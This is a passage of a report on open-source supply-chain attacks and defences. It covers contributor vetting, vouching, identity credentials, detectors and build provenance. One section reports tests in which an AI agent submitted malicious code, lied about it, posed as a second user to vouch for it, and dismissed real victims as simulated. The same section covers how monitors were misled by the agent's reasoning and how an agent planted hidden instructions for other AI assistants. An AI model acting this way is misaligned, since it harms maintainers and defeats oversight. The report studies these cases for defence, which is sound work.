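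Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, examined the pull request and publicly warned the maintainer that it was malicious. The agent altered the code, claimed that it had left the harmful part in by accident after private testing, and kept asking for the merge. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found it helpful.

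Demir told Reuters that he did not realize he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his conclusion once two accounts disagreed with him. He resolved his doubt by running the code in an isolated environment and asking Claude, Anthropic's own assistant, to help evaluate it. The maintainer also confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the pull request for security reasons.

The second account nearly persuaded Demir, much as the complaints about XZ Utils may have swayed Lasse Collin. Demir's test of the code did not depend on how many accounts vouched for it. But he examined the pull request without being asked, and another small project might not have had an outsider do so. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

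Red Sky Alliance also credits GitHub for holding back automatic checks on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves them. It goes too far in arguing that the reviewer could not have caught the code without this hold. A maintainer can refuse a merge whether or not the checks have run.

AISI has found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm. Mythos 5 did more damage in a separate Anthropic test. According to Red Sky Alliance, it published malware on PyPI that ran on 15 real systems within an hour. Anyone can upload a new package to PyPI, so no maintainer had the chance to refuse it.

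### Replaying the incident

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. They shared findings as they worked, so their conclusions are not fully independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Both groups found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

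The central question was whether the agent had known that its targets were real. It had called them "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the agent from just before it submitted the malicious change. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

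After about four additions, Mythos 5 correctly answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack, including in all 25 runs with the full 16 additions. A further section telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find those three runs concerning. The drop from 25 to 3 also shows that a plain prohibition changed the model's behavior when facts about the likely harm had not. AISI's original prompts contained no such prohibition. Adding one takes almost no effort, but a failure rate of about one in eight is far too high to rely on it alone.

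Other models showed the same mismatch between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

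### How the model reasoned about its targets

Depending on the model, the written reasoning explicitly mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack. When Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned such harm, it often also included a reason to continue. In one run, the model noted that a real user was active in a public discussion, then wrote that the setup was "presumably staged".

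When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. In 90% of its answers it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers now have such files. In 49% it treated an invitation to contribute as a sign of a trap, though open-source projects routinely invite contributions. Some of its arguments were circular. It reasoned that a responsible test would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the test.

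Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it finish its task. Every clearly invalid argument, they note, favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments tend to support the wrong answer. Their comparison with other models is more convincing, because Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did, which a lack of ability can't explain. They suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks even when its reasoning was unsound, but they lacked the information about its training needed to show this.

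Anthropic had found a similar bias in four other incidents. It says the Claude models in those cases had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Their behavior was more understandable than that of AISI's agents, which knew that they could reach outside sites. SC Media reports that the agent's reasoning in the July incident showed signs that it sometimes recognized it was acting in the real world.

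Self-serving reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitoring program would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that relies on an agent's stated reasons can be misled by them, just as a maintainer can be misled by a pull request's description.

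### How other models compared

To test whether the behavior was specific to the July incident, the same team wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent had a cybersecurity task and could attack an unrelated project or person while carrying it out. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and what most often stopped it in the other runs.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
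|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
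| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 mostly gave up when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since it ran out of room to continue in about three quarters of its runs.

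The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but it's unclear why. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs. The newer models did so much more often, so they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this suspicion or improved training explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better training. Settling the question would require observing the models in situations they don't recognize as tests.

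The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, for a different reason. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that the responses it was receiving were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if it had believed the targets were real. Even so, the attacks were outside its assigned task, and a model can be wrong when it dismisses its targets as simulated, as Mythos 5 was.

### From a test to ordinary use

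AISI cautions that it observed a few events under very specific conditions and can't tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. Its agents had a task that required breaking into computers, while an agent asked to fix a bug has much less reason to attack anyone. The later experiments used the same kind of task, so they don't show how models behave in other work.

AISI also notes that the models it tested were not commercially available in that configuration. However, according to iTnews, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the filters built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Some Mythos 5 users may therefore have the model in a state fairly close to the one AISI tested.

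The matplotlib case provides some evidence that the test can't, because the agent was working on ordinary open-source projects for a member of the public, with no special preparation by a laboratory. But its actions were much milder, and nobody can confirm that it acted alone. AISI has detailed records of its agents' actions and reasoning, while Shambaugh has only what appeared in public and an anonymous person's account.

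### Compared with the XZ Utils campaign

Jia Tan spent more than two years on XZ Utils, sending useful patches for months before other accounts began pressing Collin to share control. The myNetwork agent had at most three days and no record of helpful work, so a maintainer had much less reason to trust it. It was also seeking only a single merge, whereas Jia Tan gained lasting authority over the project.

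The false identities also behaved differently. Those suspected of helping Jia Tan complained to Collin over about two months and said little about any particular piece of code. The agent's second account appeared only after Demir had objected to a change, and it defended that change. The timing could have aroused suspicion. Anyone could also examine the agent's malicious code in the pull request, whereas Jia Tan kept an essential part of the backdoor out of the public repository.

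The runs don't show whether agents would wait long enough to carry out a long campaign, because AISI ended them after a few days and nothing in the task rewarded waiting. The agents did do some of what a longer campaign would require. They worked continuously, and some continued from where an earlier agent had stopped, using the accounts it had left behind.

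## Checks on people: track record, identity, vouching and warning signs

Sinan Can Demir exposed the malicious pull request to myNetwork by running the code, without knowing who had sent it. Maintainers can't examine every change that closely, so they also judge the person behind it. They may consider the person's past work, recommendations, identity documents, employer or country. These are all useful evidence, but none directly shows whether the person will misuse their access.

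### A record of good work

A long record shows that whoever controls an account can do the work and has kept doing it, but not why they did it. Jia Tan's record was mostly real work, much of which is still in XZ Utils. A short record, such as the six commits PyTorch requires for its build module, shows even less.

After the break-in at kernel.org, kernel developers discussed identity checks on the Linux Kernel Mailing List (*kernel.org status*, 2011). Thomas Gleixner dismissed identity cards because people had got their keys signed by showing fake ones. Another developer replied that the reputation someone built up under a name was important, and that it hardly mattered whether the name was real. Signatures, the developer added, helped stop anyone else from using the name. But the developer warned that someone with a good reputation could still "suddenly turn mad or evil", and that only code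 review and an understanding of people could help with that.

Torvalds took a similar view that year. According to Linux Pro Magazine, he had checked a few signatures after the break-in but relied more on whether commits and emails read as he expected from their authors. This is a good way to notice a stolen account if the thief behaves differently from the owner, but it doesn't work against someone who has kept up the same false persona since their first patch.

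One malicious commit may not damage a contributor's good record. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies. Participants said the most effective way to write a malicious commit was to copy sample code from a public catalog of common programming weaknesses. The author could then pass the commit off as a well-known mistake.

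### Vouching

Some maintainers want a trusted person to recommend a newcomer. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a system for doing this. Willison (2026) describes it as a response to the large number of worthless AI-written pull requests.

In *Vouch*, Hashimoto (writing as mitchellh) explains that a project keeps a text file of approved usernames. Someone with permission to change the project's code can add a newcomer by posting a comment. A program checks the author of each new pull request against the file. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone who isn't on its list.

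This system would have delayed the agent that attacked myNetwork, since its pull request would have closed before anyone read it. The agent would first have had to persuade a maintainer to approve one of its identities. Jia Tan would probably have received approval within weeks. A vouch lets a person propose changes, so a maintainer can reasonably give one to somebody who merely seems competent. It would be a mistake to treat that vouch later as evidence that the person is safe to give publishing rights.

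Vouch also lets a project accept other projects' lists. This saves honest contributors from applying repeatedly, but it can also spread one maintainer's misjudgment to other projects. Jia Tan contributed to libarchive before XZ Utils, and a shared list might have carried acceptance at libarchive over to XZ Utils. The system exempts people who can already change the code, so it wouldn't stop someone using a stolen maintainer account, who could also vouch for other accounts.

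### Verified identity

The kernel already has a stricter form of vouching. To join its web of trust, a developer needs two other kernel developers to sign their key, according to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, by LF Decentralized Trust, a Linux Foundation group that works on digital identity. The group wants to replace this system, objecting that the signatures publicly reveal who knows whom and that Konstantin Ryabitsev has to maintain the keys by hand, which would be too much work for most projects.

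Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, asked for an alternative in October 2024, citing the XZ Utils attack. Affinidi, a company helping to develop the alternative, calls it Linux ID. An issuer, which could be an employer, a government authority or the Linux Foundation, checks that a contributor is a real person and gives them a digital credential. The contributor can then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that they hold a credential without giving their name. A maintainer who trusts the contributor can sign a second credential that records their relationship.

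Each person is supposed to get only one personhood credential. Membership of one project could also serve as an introduction to another. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), a proposal for a talk at a kernel conference in October, described the system as ready for kernel.org to adopt. The system's developers planned to have a version for maintainers to review the same week.

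Limiting each person to one credential would make sock puppets harder to create. If Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens were false identities, whoever ran them would have needed another willing person for each name. But Kumar and Ens presented themselves as users with complaints, and few projects would require a credential before listening to a complaint. An AI agent couldn't pass an honest identity check on its own, although its operator could let it use their credential.

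Verifying identity offers much less protection when the attacker is a government. If an intelligence agency ran the Jia Tan account, it had real employees who could have applied for credentials, and it could have given them genuine documents in false names. Allowing governments to issue credentials makes this easier. Verifying a person's identity also doesn't establish their intent. The contractor who redirected funds at SushiSwap was authorized to work on the code.

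### Employers

An employer has usually checked a person's name, can discipline them and may confirm that they work there. But that confirmation is only as reliable as the employer's hiring process. Reed and colleagues mention the "North Korean developer" problem, in which North Koreans use false identities to get remote programming jobs. A contributor with a company email address could be one of them, or a thief using a real employee's account. The October attacker on LiteLLM used tokens belonging to two engineers whose employer knew who they were. Judging people by affiliation can also be unfair to their colleagues, as it was when the kernel's maintainers banned the University of Minnesota.

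Even so, some organizations now check the identity of every open-source maintainer, according to participants quoted by Hamer and colleagues. Others at the meeting thought these organizations misunderstood how open source works. Customers of open-source software often don't know the person who wrote it but can see all the work, whereas customers of commercial software know the company but can't see how it wrote the code.

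### Nationality

In 2025 several American organizations argued that users should also consider where contributors live. In May, the security company Hunted Labs reported that developers in Moscow controlled easyjson, a library common in US military software. Red Cell Partners, which incubated Hunted Labs, said the developers worked for VK, a large Russian internet company.

In August Hunted Labs examined fast-glob, a tool that helps programs find files. Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025) reported that users downloaded it about 70 million times a week and that at least 30 of the US Defense Department's ready-made software packages contained it. Its only maintainer, Denis Malinochkin, worked for the Russian technology company Yandex.

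Hunted Labs worried that Russia's security services could force Malinochkin to add malicious code to fast-glob, though it knew of none there and had nothing against him personally. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, made the same argument, saying Malinochkin might be "totally fine" but was subject to laws outside his control. Barnes is now a president at Red Cell Partners, so he has a commercial interest in Hunted Labs' findings. Malinochkin replied that he had started fast-glob before joining Yandex, that it had never been part of his job there, and that nobody had ever asked him to tamper with it.

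The same month, Strider's *Lying in Wait* (2025) reported that more than 21% of contributors to openvino-genai, which runs generative AI models on ordinary computers, had affiliations or work relationships that Strider considered a security threat. Its two examples were people who had worked for Russian companies under US sanctions. Strider's announcement doesn't describe any harmful code by either person, and past employment is poor evidence of current loyalty. Strider, which sells a tool for finding such connections, also cites attacks on the Log4Shell flaw as an example of states exploiting open source. The flaw was accidental, so checking contributors' backgrounds would not have prevented it.

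In December Senator Tom Cotton asked the US national cyber director to help the government track contributions from developers in adversary nations, according to Senator Cotton's office (2025).

Critics of the reports on easyjson and fast-glob thought that a maintainer's country was a poor guide to intent. An August post on the blog Open Source Security (2025), responding to the fast-glob coverage, argued that Russian agents wouldn't plant a backdoor in a package that openly belonged to someone in Russia. They would pretend to be from somewhere else, as Jia Tan may have done. Maintainers can also easily leave their country out. The security company Anchore checked several popular JavaScript packages and found that only React, which Meta created, listed a real location. A search by stated country would therefore mostly find people with nothing to hide.

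The critics are right about intent, but Hunted Labs' point about coercion is more serious. An honest maintainer can be threatened, and being open about where he lives doesn't protect him. However, criminals can threaten people in any country, and governments other than Russia's can also compel their residents. A second maintainer in another country would protect better than a ban. Hayden Smith, a co-founder of Hunted Labs, told Nextgov/FCW that relying on a lone maintainer for critical software was extremely risky regardless of geography. Bans can also remove the person who best understands the code, as the removal of Russian maintainers from the kernel may have done.

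### What the checks cost honest people

Most of these checks are easier for a well-funded attacker than for an honest volunteer with little money. An intelligence agency can send someone to a conference to get a key signed, while a student in a poor country may not be able to afford the trip and may have no employer to confirm who they are. Other people use pseudonyms because they fear harassment or their own government. Linux ID should help them if they can find an issuer they trust with their real name.

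Vouching also has drawbacks. Ghostty required past contributors to apply like everyone else. It puts people who repeatedly submit poor work on a public list of "bad actors", and Vouch lets other projects use such lists. A beginner who used an AI tool badly could be blocked by projects they had never contacted.

Projects can reduce these drawbacks by checking contributors more closely as they gain more power. A pseudonymous contributor is a fairly small risk if somebody else reads every change, but a much greater one with sole control of releases. By the time a contributor is considered for that role, the project has had time to get to know them, and a video call or a meeting would be a reasonable request.

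### The warning signs of April 2024

On 15 April 2024, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam published a list of eight warning signs on behalf of the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The table compares these signs with the cases.

| Warning sign | XZ Utils | myNetwork | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly but aggressive, persistent pursuit by little-known people | Yes, from Kumar and Ens | Yes; the agent kept asking for a merge | The emails to OpenJS |
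| Request to make a new or unknown person a maintainer | Yes, but others asked on Jia Tan's behalf | No | The emails to OpenJS |
| Endorsement by unknown accounts | Yes | Yes, from the agent's second account | Probably fake "likes" on the Hugging Face Hub |
| Unreadable binary files in a change | Yes, disguised as test data | Not reported | None |
| Deliberately obscure source code | Yes, in the build script | Not reported | None |
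| Security problems that gradually get worse | Possibly | No | None |
| Unusual build or release steps | Yes, in the release artifact | No | Both LiteLLM attacks |
| False urgency | Yes | Not reported | The emails to OpenJS |

XZ Utils matches the list of warning signs so well because the list largely came from it. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam wrote it 17 days after the backdoor became public, and used XZ Utils as their example for two of the signs. They get one example slightly wrong. They say the XZ Utils problem began when a safe printing function was replaced, but Jia Tan made that change in libarchive, a different project.

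The myNetwork case is a fairer test because it happened more than two years later. The two signs that clearly appeared, persistence and an endorsement from an unknown account, were visible before the maintainer closed the pull request. In the LiteLLM attacks, no stranger approached a maintainer, so only the sign about unusual releases could have helped.

Honest people also show these warning signs. Hector Martin persistently pressured the kernel's maintainers over Rust, real users often complain that a fix is urgent, and compression libraries need binary test files. A maintainer who notices a sign should therefore slow down and insist on the usual review before accusing anyone. This delays an honest contributor by a few days, but it may stop an attacker who needs a hurried decision.

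The alert also recommends reviewing a project's committers periodically and asking whether anyone has seen them at meetings or events. This check might have raised questions about Jia Tan, but it would also have raised them about many honest volunteers. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam acknowledge that their security recommendations won't stop a persistent social engineer.

### Searching public data for attackers

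Researchers have tried to automate these judgments. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) collected the public histories of XZ Utils and 19 other projects connected with systemd, then searched them for two patterns taken from accounts of Jia Tan's behavior.

The first was merging one's own pull requests without review soon after joining a project. Of 1,996 people who had opened pull requests, 40 had merged at least one of their own without review. Nealon kept those who had done so within two years of their first commit. He excluded anyone whose first commit was more than four years old and a few records with nonsensical dates. Four people remained, including Jia Tan, who had merged without review ten months after a first commit.

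The second pattern was doing an unusually large share of a project's work in a short time. Nealon looked for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while present for less than 20% of its history. After the same four-year exclusion, this search also left four people. Jia Tan wrote 17.4% of the commits in XZ Utils while present for 12.5% of its history.

The other names belonged to five people, and Nealon found no sign that any of them was malicious. One, who appeared in both searches, had become the main maintainer of a project after meeting the previous maintainer. Others had a company email address or a long history with their project. An honest person working alone under a pseudonym would have been much harder to clear, and Nealon warns against presuming malice or discouraging such people.

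Both searches found Jia Tan, but Nealon had designed them around Jia Tan and the data contained no other known attacker. An attacker who knew the rules could wait two years before merging their own work, or have a second account approve it.

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* has a similar weakness, since it examined only XZ Utils. It found that Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines each time they edited a file, compared with 47 for Lasse Collin. Jia Tan's many translations and documents could explain part of that difference. Jia Tan's influence on the code, measured by which files each developer had edited, peaked around the time of the attack. The backdoor was added at unusual hours, but so was some harmless work.

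The same paper used software to group Jia Tan's messages by features such as sentence length and tone. The messages separated best into two groups, which the paper takes as a hint that two people shared the account. This is weak evidence because the method produces however many groups the researcher requests, and one person can write differently when answering a bug report and when arguing. Automatic translation could also make one person's style vary.

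Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, scored projects instead of people. They started with 319 important Debian packages and assessed the 66 that had a valid public repository on GitHub. Each received four scores, which they combined as follows:

Risk = 0.3 × dependency impact + 0.2 × places to hide code + 0.3 × community weakness + 0.2 × automation weakness

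Dependency impact measures how many important packages rely on the project. Community weakness covers the project's popularity, its review habits and how easily someone can gain authority. GPT-4o, a language model, helped with tasks such as checking whether pull requests matched their descriptions.

More than half of the packages (53%) were at high risk for how easily someone could gain authority over them, measured by the number of maintainers and reviewers and how many pull requests people typically submitted before getting those roles. About 35% of the packages had high-risk binary files among their tests. These results could help a foundation decide which projects to support, but they can't identify the next target because the authority measure flags too many packages.

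The ranking hardly changed when Yan and colleagues varied the weights by about 10% or used other language models. The score is therefore stable under these changes, but this doesn't show that it predicts attacks. The only attack they compared it with was the one on XZ Utils, which had inspired the design. They also say that XZ Utils' automation settings on GitHub helped activate the backdoor, but the backdoor's trigger ran when Linux distributions built their own packages.

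### How often a flag would be right

Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because hostile contributors are probably rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one contributor in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of hostile contributors and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. About 99% of the contributors it flags would then be honest.

Among a million contributors, 100 would be hostile and the detector would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest contributors. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or about 1 in 106, would be correct. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

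| Invented assumptions | Flags per million contributors | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,094 | About 1 in 106 |
| The detector catches every hostile contributor | 10,099 | About 1 in 101 |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of honest contributors | 1,095 | About 1 in 12 |
| One contributor in 100 is hostile | 19,400 | About 1 in 2 |

Catching the last few attackers barely improves the result, while reducing false alarms improves it greatly. The last row shows the benefit of checking a smaller group in which attackers are more common. People about to receive publishing rights may be such a group, since an attacker has more reason than most contributors to seek those rights.

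Nealon's first search flagged four people out of about 2,000. One was a known attacker, and the other three, 0.15% of the rest, were flagged wrongly. One flag in four was right only because the data included a known attacker among so few people. If one contributor in 10,000 were hostile and the search caught all of them, about 1 flag in 16 would be right. A security team could manage that if it treated a flag as a reason to look further, but a project that automatically blocked everyone flagged would turn away 15 honest people for each attacker.

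### Supporting maintainers

Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam call support for maintainers the "primary deterrent" against social engineering. A maintainer with enough time and help is less likely to accept a stranger's offer out of exhaustion. Collin was maintaining XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby when the complaints began.

Many important projects are in a similar position. Using public data, the Open Source Security post found that roughly 13,000 packages on npm, the JavaScript package index, had more than a million downloads in a month, and about half of those had a single maintainer. Across all of npm, about 900,000 people were sole maintainers, with an average of more than four packages each. The post describes such maintainers as badly underpaid and overworked, but its data doesn't cover their pay or hours.

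Alpha-Omega, a project funded by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, pays for security work on important software, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund gives public money to open-source organizations. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, but that is a small sum for the number of people who need help. Split evenly among the roughly 6,500 popular npm packages with one maintainer, it would come to about $1,900 each.

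There is little evidence that funding prevents attacks. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam say that Alpha-Omega's support for Node.js and jQuery had a "proven impact", but they give no figures, and the OpenJS Foundation, which Bender Ginn runs, has benefited from such funding. Participants in the meeting of US agencies also considered Alpha-Omega's work with Apache Airflow successful. That work involved auditing Airflow's dependencies and finding or creating alternatives, which is useful but doesn't show whether Airflow's maintainers could better resist pressure.

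Paying Collin would have freed some of his time, but he also needed someone he could trust to share the work. Paying maintainers also does little to prevent attacks that use stolen access, since LiteLLM had paid staff and still published malware.

The failed approach to OpenJS is better evidence that maintainers benefit from having colleagues. The emails went to a council of several people, who noticed that senders with different names used overlapping email addresses. The foundation also recognized a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects it didn't host, and reported its concerns to the US government's cybersecurity agency. By contrast, Collin received complaints on a small mailing list, where Jia Tan was the person best placed to support him.

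## Checks on code, builds and releases

The attacker who published malware through LiteLLM in October 2026 would have passed most checks on people, because the stolen accounts belonged to engineers the company knew. Checks on the software itself can still work here, because they compare code, files and results and don't depend on anyone's reputation.

### A second reader, human or AI

Requiring a second reviewer for every change helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses a planted flaw 40% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Two reviewers of the disguised test files in XZ Utils would have made closely related mistakes, since neither could have read the compressed bytes. A second reviewer could still have asked how Jia Tan made the files, which might have delayed the attack.

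Sinan Can Demir, a second reader, stopped the malicious pull request to myNetwork by running the code himself. A practitioner at a meeting summarized by Lin and colleagues recommended having several people check each commit, so that one person's mistake isn't enough to let a bad one through. But GitHub can only count the accounts that approve something, not verify that different people are using them. In October, the LiteLLM attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

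An AI system can act as an extra reviewer. It reads every line of a long change, including the generated build scripts that people usually skip, and it costs little to rerun after each edit. It might well have noticed the stray full stop that disabled a protection in XZ Utils. But an AI reviewer that sees only the repository could not have found the XZ Utils trigger, which was only in the release artifact.

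There is much less evidence about how AI reviewers handle deliberate attacks than about how they handle ordinary bugs. Meta's figures for its automatic approval system cover accidental mistakes by its own employees. Attackers can also target the AI reviewer itself, as the myNetwork agent did when it tried to get developers' AI assistants to follow hidden instructions. Replacing human reviewers with AI is therefore risky, though AI review is useful alongside them.

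### Building from reviewed source

Review only protects users if the release contains the code that people reviewed. A project can require its release machine to take source code only from the reviewed branch of the repository. This would have kept the trigger script out of the XZ Utils release. To get around the rule, Jia Tan would have had to put the script in the repository, where other people could have seen it. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Arch Linux responded to the attack by switching its XZ Utils builds to the Git repository on 28 March 2024, and the operating system Haiku switched to snapshots of the repository two days later.

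The rule doesn't help if an attacker can upload a package without the release machine, as attackers did with LiteLLM in March 2026. Its effectiveness also depends on who can change the release machine's settings. In October the attacker used the organization owner's token to make the machine take code from a malicious repository.

Users could protect themselves better if they could see whether a project had followed its own rules. The latest version of the SLSA specification includes a way to record this. According to *Mini Shai-Hulud* (SLSA, 2026), the record shows whether the repository's protections were active when someone made a commit, whether the commit met the review requirements, and which identities took part. A company could refuse any release without a satisfactory record. This might have given LiteLLM's users a reason to reject the malicious version in October, because the attacker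 had turned off the repository's protections.

An independent rebuild checks the released package rather than the process that produced it. It would probably have exposed both malicious LiteLLM releases, since neither came from the project's reviewed code. For XZ Utils, the rebuild would have had to start from the repository, because a rebuild from the published archive would have reproduced the backdoor and matched the release.

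Practitioners disagree about whether reproducible builds are worth the effort. Some participants at the meeting told Lin and colleagues that they saw little value in getting the same output twice and preferred a signed record of how the software was built. Others thought reproducible builds were achievable with enough work. Details such as the build time can make two untampered files differ, so a project has to remove these differences before comparing files is of much use. One participant suggested that projects that can't make their builds reproducible should at least make sure others can rebuild their software.

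The other difficulty is that there may be little time to check a release. Distributions had weeks to compare XZ Utils 5.6.0 with its source, but PyPI offered LiteLLM's October release for less than two hours. A rebuild would have helped most users only if their installers had waited for the result.

### What an attestation shows

A provenance attestation shows where a release was built, but not whether its contents are safe. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools for building web applications. They were all published within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Every version carried a valid attestation that named the correct repository and release workflow. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including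 some belonging to the AI company Mistral.

The attestations were accurate because TanStack's real release system had produced them. SLSA identifies several weaknesses that made this possible. An automatic workflow ran an outsider's code with the project's own permissions. The machines that tested changes and the machines that published releases shared a cache of files kept to speed up later builds. Code running during a release could read the credential used for publishing.

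SLSA grades build systems by how well they resist such interference. At level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs a record of what it did. At level 3, the service must also prevent builds from affecting one another or accessing its signing credentials. npm's attestations meet level 2. According to SLSA, a level 3 system would have prevented the TanStack attack, though not the misconfigured workflow that started it. Level 3 would not have stopped LiteLLM's October release, because LiteLLM's pipeline treated the attacker as an authorized engineer and signed the malware normally.

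Level 3 also requires trusting someone. On GitHub, developers reach it by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own. This limits the damage an individual developer can do, but whoever controls the shared workflow can affect every project that uses it.

Checking that TanStack's packages came from the expected repository and workflow would not have caught the malicious ones. However, both workflow runs that published them ended in failure because one of the project's own tests had found a problem. Standard tools for checking attestations don't check whether the run failed, but an alert for packages published by a failed run could have shortened the attack by hours.

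On 28 August, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* described a malicious npm package that had valid provenance, as in the TanStack case. The package stole cloud credentials and republished itself on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, a package index for Ruby.

Attestations work against impostors. Whoever uploaded the fake torchtriton package in 2022 could not have produced an attestation from PyTorch's repository, so an installer that required one would have rejected the package. Few users benefit unless their installers check attestations automatically.

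Trusted Publishing lets a registered workflow publish without a stored password, so it must identify that workflow correctly. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that npm's version relied on a repository's name instead of its permanent ID number. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages at risk, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

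### Outsiders' code and expiring keys

The TanStack attack started with a pull request that nobody had to merge. Requiring a maintainer to read and approve it before any machine ran its code would probably have stopped the attack at the start. PyTorch requires this approval for outside contributors, and GitHub's hold on automatic checks for newcomers delayed the agent that attacked myNetwork.

Approval offers no protection when the attacker already has authority, as Jia Tan did, or when harmful code arrives inside a trusted tool, as it did in LiteLLM's copy of Trivy. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM advises projects to avoid the type of workflow TanStack used, because it is hard to make safe. Avoiding such workflows is more reliable than asking a busy maintainer to notice every dangerous change.

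Credentials that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them. LiteLLM accidentally published its master key on 27 May, and the attacker first used it 136 days later, on 10 October. If the key had expired after 90 days, it would have stopped working on 25 August, even though staff forgot to cancel it. The PyPI token stolen in the March attack was also long-lived. Without such a token, the attackers would have had to go through the project's release system, which is harder and leaves more traces.

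Short-lived credentials help much less when the attacker already has access to the machine that receives them. TanStack's publishing credential was short-lived too, but the malware used it as soon as the release system issued it. Projects therefore also have to keep publishing credentials away from code that doesn't need them.

### Waiting before installing

Users can avoid many malicious releases by refusing to install very new ones, a practice security engineers call a dependency cooldown. In its report on the March attack, PyPI recommends setting a waiting period for the whole computer, so that it applies whenever pip or uv, two common Python installers, fetches a package. The setting can then also cover packages installed by code agents. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's.

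The length of the wait matters, so the table compares the three days in PyPI's example with seven days. For each release, it counts the time from publication until the package index blocked the release or, for XZ Utils, until Andres Freund's public warning.

| Release | Time available before removal or warning | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
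| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Fails | Avoids it |
| XZ Utils 5.6.1, March 2024 | 20 days | Fails | Fails |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, February 2024 | 34 days | Fails | Fails |

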